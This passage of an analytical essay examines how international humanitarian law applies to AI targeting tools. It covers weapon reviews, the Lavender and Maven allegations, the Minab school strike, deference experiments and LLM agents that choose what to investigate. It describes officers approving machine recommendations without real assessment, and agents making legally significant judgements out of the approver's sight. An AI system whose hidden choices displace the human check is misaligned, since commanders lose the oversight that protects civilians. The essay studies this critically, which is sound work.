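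Reviews generally leave proportionality to the commander, but they cannot do so entirely if the weapon does the weighing. Kwik and colleagues think that if an army leaves a phase of targeting to a machine, someone must show that the machine can carry out the legal tests for that phase. Reviewers could compare the weapon's casualty estimates with the results of past strikes and run its rules on thousands of simulated attacks, which would quickly expose a formula that approves attacks with no military value. They could also reject a limit of fifty civilians per tank as excessive in any plausible war. But they could not establish that one civilian per tank will be acceptable in a war that has not started, when they may not know who the enemy will be.

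The sensible result is an approval with conditions, such as a maximum value, a type of terrain and a requirement to reset the value before each mission. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these conditions can go into the weapon's manual. Users may assume that the people before them acted in good faith, since nobody can know everything about a complex system. If they use the weapon outside those conditions, a court may treat that as evidence of what they knew or intended.

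An approval also applies only to the weapon the reviewers examined. If the software continues to learn during operations, the weapon gradually becomes a different one, and some states have told the same researchers that they would never use such systems. Raising a preset limit from one civilian to ten could matter just as much. A state's review should therefore cover changes to the limits as well as to the hardware.

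### Whether programmers plan attacks

If programmers are among those who "plan" an attack under Article 57, as Jensen's broad reading implies, the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack binds the people who choose *p* or the limit for a tank. That conclusion is hard to accept when an engineer sets a default limit years before a war and cannot estimate either the expected civilian harm or the military advantage.

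Whether a programmer counts as planning an attack should depend on what the programmer does, not on the job title. Suppose a contractor at headquarters raises the limit for launchers in the valley on the night of a mission because the commander wants more strikes. She knows the area and the purpose, and the limit she sets will help determine who dies. It would be strange to say that the officer who drew the search area planned the attack but she did not. The case is weakest for an analyst who labelled training examples years earlier.

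The law can still apply to developers whom the phrase does not cover. Bo and colleagues conclude that people who develop an autonomous weapon intending to attack civilians, or knowing that it will cause excessive harm, could face prosecution for war crimes. They also find that the law has not settled when a developer's work counts as taking part in a crime that someone else commits with the weapon. An honest mistake such as the inverted formula is rarely a crime, because the main international definitions of unlawful attacks do not cover negligence. The state could still be responsible if one of its agents breached an IHL duty during development. That makes the review more important, especially now that the GGE's adopted text no longer refers to design.

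## Whether approving a machine's recommendation counts as an assessment

On the view that someone must assess each target, having a person approve every strike may not be enough. If software found the target, estimated the harm and suggested the weapon, that person may have done little more than agree. Gulf News quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who asks what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of giving the machine "a rubber stamp".

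The rules on autonomous weapons barely address software that advises a human on targeting. According to IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not extend to software that recommends targets or ranks options for commanders. The GGE's description of a lethal autonomous weapon does not cover such software either, so long as a human operator intervenes before the strike. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that these systems formally preserve human authority, but that time pressure, limited human attention and the software's opacity leave people with a marginal role in the decision. Article 57 still applies because whoever approves the strike is deciding upon an attack.

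### What an approval has to contain

Suppose the officer in the valley has decision-support software instead of a searching weapon. It analyses the drone's video and shows a launcher on her screen, with a confidence score of 92 per cent, an estimate of one civilian death, and buttons to approve or reject. She presses "approve" after five seconds.

A commander who approves a machine's recommendation has authorised the strike, but she has not necessarily assessed the target. One way to tell is to ask whether she would have noticed a reason to refuse, such as the object being a crane or a family standing beside it. If she would not have noticed, her approval adds nothing to the software's output. She need not repeat all the work behind the recommendation, but she has to examine enough of it for her decision to depend on the facts.

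How long a check takes depends on the target. A few seconds of live video may be enough to recognise a launcher in an open field. Establishing that a building still houses a headquarters may require comparing old and new photographs and telephoning an analyst. A fixed legal minimum review time per target would therefore be arbitrary, although a very short review can leave no time for a serious check of a complicated target.

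She also needs to see the evidence for the score and know how old that evidence is. A score of 92 per cent could come from this morning's video or from a record that nobody has updated for years. The estimate of one death is also of little use until she knows whether it comes from a count of people near the launcher or an average for farmland.

Error rates are easy to misread. Suppose the drone's video covers 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers, and the software correctly flags nine of the ten. The officer needs to know what share of all its flags are right, and that depends mostly on how often it mistakes other vehicles for launchers.

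| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | False alarms | Launchers flagged | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | About 10 | 9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | About 1 | 9 | 90% |

In the top row, a manufacturer could truthfully call the software 90 per cent accurate even though more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. An officer who knew only the advertised accuracy would trust its flags far too much.

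Finally, she must be able to refuse. Formal authority is not enough if she has to justify rejections in writing but not approvals, if her superiors judge her by the number of strikes, or if a rejected target goes to a more willing colleague.

### Software and intelligence officers

Commanders have always approved targets that other people found. A general who relies on a competent intelligence staff, without interviewing every informant, is still thought to have made an assessment. If that reliance is lawful, why should relying on software be different?

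*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, a military practice in which the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. This trust rests on competence in the assigned task and a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend the model to machines, though they consider machines only partly able to meet several of its principles.

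*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute, adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque because fear, memory and time pressure shape them. Software can record what information it processed and which options it rejected, and this record may be better evidence against a commander than an officer's recollection.

At Kunduz, Colonel Klein's staff questioned a human informant at least seven times and still got the wrong answer. Software can keep a log of what it did, but the log helps an investigator more than it helps the officer, who has to decide before anyone reads it.

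The stronger reason to treat staff differently is that an analyst can volunteer a doubt that nobody thought to ask about. She may mention that the photograph is old, or that she has never seen a launcher parked that way. She is also bound by the law. Software flags only the problems that its designers or users have provided for, so the people who rely on it need to know which checks it performs. The difference is one of degree, since analysts also miss things and designers can build in many warnings. Even so, an army has to test software to find out the kind of thing a commander might learn about an analyst by working with her for a year.

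### Allegations from Gaza

The best-known allegations about rubber-stamping concern Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 of them early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, often the only check was that the person was a man. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings and other structures as targets.

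The Israeli army rejected this account, saying it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The army's description of its directives and the officers' description of what they did could both be true, since soldiers under pressure do not always follow directives. Outsiders cannot know without the records. The officers were anonymous, but several gave similar accounts of work they had done themselves.

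If the allegation about the 20 seconds is accurate, the reviewers did not assess whether the target was a fighter. Checking that a voice or face was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The sources also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, and that the army knew from this that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there wrongly, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

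A defender could argue that the sample was a human assessment, made earlier and for the whole class. Schmitt and Thurnher make this kind of argument for autonomous weapons. But a reviewer who knows the list's error rate still doesn't know which one of ten men is the civilian. If more time or a second source could have helped identify him, the army had to use it, because it had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

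### The pace of the war with Iran

More is public about the American use of Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested munitions and directions of attack. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes.

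An officer who receives a recommendation together with a finished legal argument for it has to look elsewhere for reasons to disagree, because the document is unlikely to supply any. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. His statement does not describe what they examined before approving the strikes.

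A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. People could still have assessed each one at that pace, because many can work at once and staff had prepared some of the targets long before. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, which 63 people can do in an eight-hour shift. Whether the targets could have been properly checked therefore depends on the number of qualified reviewers as well as the pace.

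*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, that person would have needed about three months of working days to check the first day's list. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, whereas it had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts.

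### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

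Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to that database. The old classification went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

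In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who blame the people who build target lists over many years. The compound was probably already on such a list, and reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

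The two accounts agree that people made the record and that it was wrong. They differ over whether misplaced trust in Maven helped the error go uncorrected, as the officials in the inquiry say it did. No public evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* had reported in October that senior officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections, while members of Congress sought to force its release.

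Minab is a clear example of how several approvals can fail to provide several checks. Suppose one in ten targets on a list is wrong, and a reviewer with separate evidence catches four out of five mistakes. Two targets in a hundred will still be wrong. But if the reviewer reads only the database entry that produced the recommendation, he may catch none of the mistakes, and a lawyer and a commander who read the same entry after him may catch none either. Many people can approve a target this way without anyone assessing whether it is still military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that vetting, which might have brought in other analysts, is optional.

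Investigators outside the Pentagon have drawn legal conclusions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It also reported that they had relied on inadequately verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site.

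The finding on precautions is easier to support than the finding of recklessness, because the United States had the analyst's note and the satellite images, could have searched the internet, and had chosen the day of the attack. Recklessness depends on what particular people realised, which the unpublished report might show.

### Experiments on deference

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested whether people defer to machines when lives are at stake, using two experiments with 558 participants in total. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone and saw eight aerial images for less than a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after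 which the participant could change the answer and decided whether to fire.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their initial answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final answers only about half the time. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong and had shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians, including children.

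These are large effects, but the set-up favoured deference. Participants had only a fading memory of a blurred picture and could not look again, so they had some reason to think the robot had seen better. They did not know that its advice was worthless. The result is better evidence about an officer who gets five seconds and a score than about one who can replay the video. It also suggests that a general warning about errors does little good without the actual error rate.

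In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave some of them a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how competent the adviser was said to be.

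Based on these results, a short introductory course could be the worst preparation for an approver, because it might remove a novice's caution without providing an expert's knowledge. The experiment did not train anyone, so this is an inference from differences between people.

Neither study tested serving officers. Lushenko (2023), in *AI and the future of warfare*, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that they could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. Their distrust might make them more careful than Holbrook's participants, but a survey of attitudes cannot establish how they would treat a recommendation late in a night shift, after hundreds of others.

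Long use of AI may also weaken the skill that a reviewer needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and colonoscopy is very different from military targeting. But unlike the experiments on deference, the study measured professionals doing real work.

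### Agents that decide what to look for

The software described so far produces a list or a score. Newer systems can also choose what to investigate. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) examines agents built on large language models. These agents break a goal into steps, use other tools to carry them out, check the results and try again. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would develop such agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have progressed with the uses she discusses.

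Her argument concerns four features of an agent. It takes the initiative, for instance by sending another drone when the first picture is poor, and decides when to ask a person for help. It interprets conflicting material, such as a video showing four vehicles and a patrol report of "a small convoy". It breaks a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as events develop. It also stores earlier results, so it may accept a lower level of confidence today because shade from trees hid a vehicle's colour last week.

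Each feature takes a choice away from the person who approves the strike. Suppose the officer types "find the launchers that threaten the supply column". The agent has to decide which launchers count as threats, which sensors to trust and when to stop looking. By the time a launcher appears on her screen, the agent has made several judgements that affect whether the attack is lawful, and she may not know that it made them.

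Davidovic proposes a modest minimum condition that human judgement be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for striking a particular target. She concludes that AI agents used to combine battlefield data or manage a battle cannot meet this condition now or in the foreseeable future. She thinks testing beforehand does not help enough because an agent's memory and changing goals take it too far from what its developers intended. People supervising it live would need another agent to keep up, and that agent would do some interpreting of its own.

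A human staff does all of this too. Intelligence officers interpret vague orders, redirect drones and decide what is worth the general's time, yet the general's judgement still explains the attack. So Davidovic's conclusion is too broad if she means that an approver can never make up for what the agent did. If the officer can open the video, see that the object is a launcher, check the surroundings herself and refuse, her judgement explains the strike even though an agent found the target.

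Her argument is much stronger when the target's status is only inferred. If an agent concludes from fuel orders, intercepted calls and last week's movements that a warehouse is a command post, there may be no single picture that the officer can check. The officer would have to reconstruct the inference, and would not have time at the pace of the Iran campaign. Even if she can reject a bad target on her screen, she cannot ask about a school that the agent left out as irrelevant to its goal.

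### What a reasonable commander does with the advice

Once most officers use such tools, what counts as reasonable may change. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vestner (2024) expects preset levels of statistical certainty to replace the test of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. Software needs numbers, so armed forces will have to quantify what the treaty leaves open. They might decide, for example, that 80 per cent certainty that an object is military removes the legal doubt. Vestner thinks the threshold could vary with the target and the expected harm but could never be below 50 per cent. A precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of sparing civilians might count as infeasible if it caused a large military disadvantage.

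He expects these definitions to spread to decisions that people make without AI, because one set of rules is simpler for an army to use and allies who fight together will share theirs. Reviewers could then check a commander's decision against a published figure, and officers in the same army might disagree less than they did in Statman and colleagues' experiment.

But an army that sets a threshold also formally accepts some error. If the scores are reliable, an army that strikes 1,000 objects, each with exactly an 80 per cent certainty of being military, will hit about 200 that are not. The percentage also covers only the doubts that the system can measure. The database entry for Minab was old and wrong, but nothing in it indicated doubt. Vestner's forecast about military practice is plausible, but such practice would change the law only if other states accepted that an attacker who meets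 its own threshold has done everything feasible.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, takes the opposite approach to the same standard. She regards proportionality as a judgement in context that no formula can replace, and she worries about how numbers affect the person making it. An early estimate of five deaths can become an anchor, so that when new information arrives the commander adjusts slightly from five instead of reassessing. A short list of options hides how many others existed. She would add pauses in which someone has to reason about the law, train officers by comparing past cases, and check forecasts of harm against what strikes actually did. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, made much the same point about checking forecasts, telling O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

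Their disagreement leaves the practical question of what the existing test requires of a commander who has the software. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, maintains that the reasonable commander test still applies and that national positions differ mainly on procedure and training. Applying the familiar parts of that test to software gives fairly definite answers.

A commander sometimes has to consult the tool. The committee on the 1999 NATO bombing expected commanders to use available technical means to identify targets, and the Galić formula requires reasonable use of available information. If software can compare satellite images in a minute and there is no hurry, an attack on a fixed site is hard to call reasonable when nobody ran the comparison. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and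 the Los Angeles Times reports that it has already caught some. A commander who skips that check in the next war will have less excuse than one who did not have it in February. But the duty depends on how well the tool does the particular job. According to Military Times, Pentagon figures put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, which is a weak basis for requiring commanders to follow its identifications.

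The law on protecting civilians never obliges anyone to strike, so it always allows a commander to overrule a recommendation to attack. Overruling a warning is harder to justify. If the software flags a building as a possible school, an officer who attacks anyway needs evidence that addresses the warning, such as recent video or a report from someone who has been inside. Her experience may give her good reason to distrust the software's estimate of how far fragments will fly, but she cannot know from experience who is in the building. Armies could easily create the wrong incentives, because an audit trail will show every recommendation that an officer refused, and a superior who wants more strikes can use it against her.

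Whether the software excuses a commander depends on why she relied on it. The battery captain failed the test because she never opened the drone report showing residents in the flats. Suppose instead that software had summarised the report for her but left out the people carrying water. If her army had tested the software's summaries and found that they almost never missed signs of civilians, and she had no other warning, a reasonable commander could have relied on this summary. If she had merely assumed that the software checked for civilians, as some of the staff at Central Command assumed that Maven checked for old data, she would have little more excuse than when she left the report unopened.

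The captain's state may have no excuse even when she does. It chose the software, decided how much to test it and set the number of people who check its results. The information that would have saved the residents was in the state's own files, just as the analyst's note about Minab was. A review limited to the last person who pressed "approve" would miss most of the decisions that made her approval worthless.
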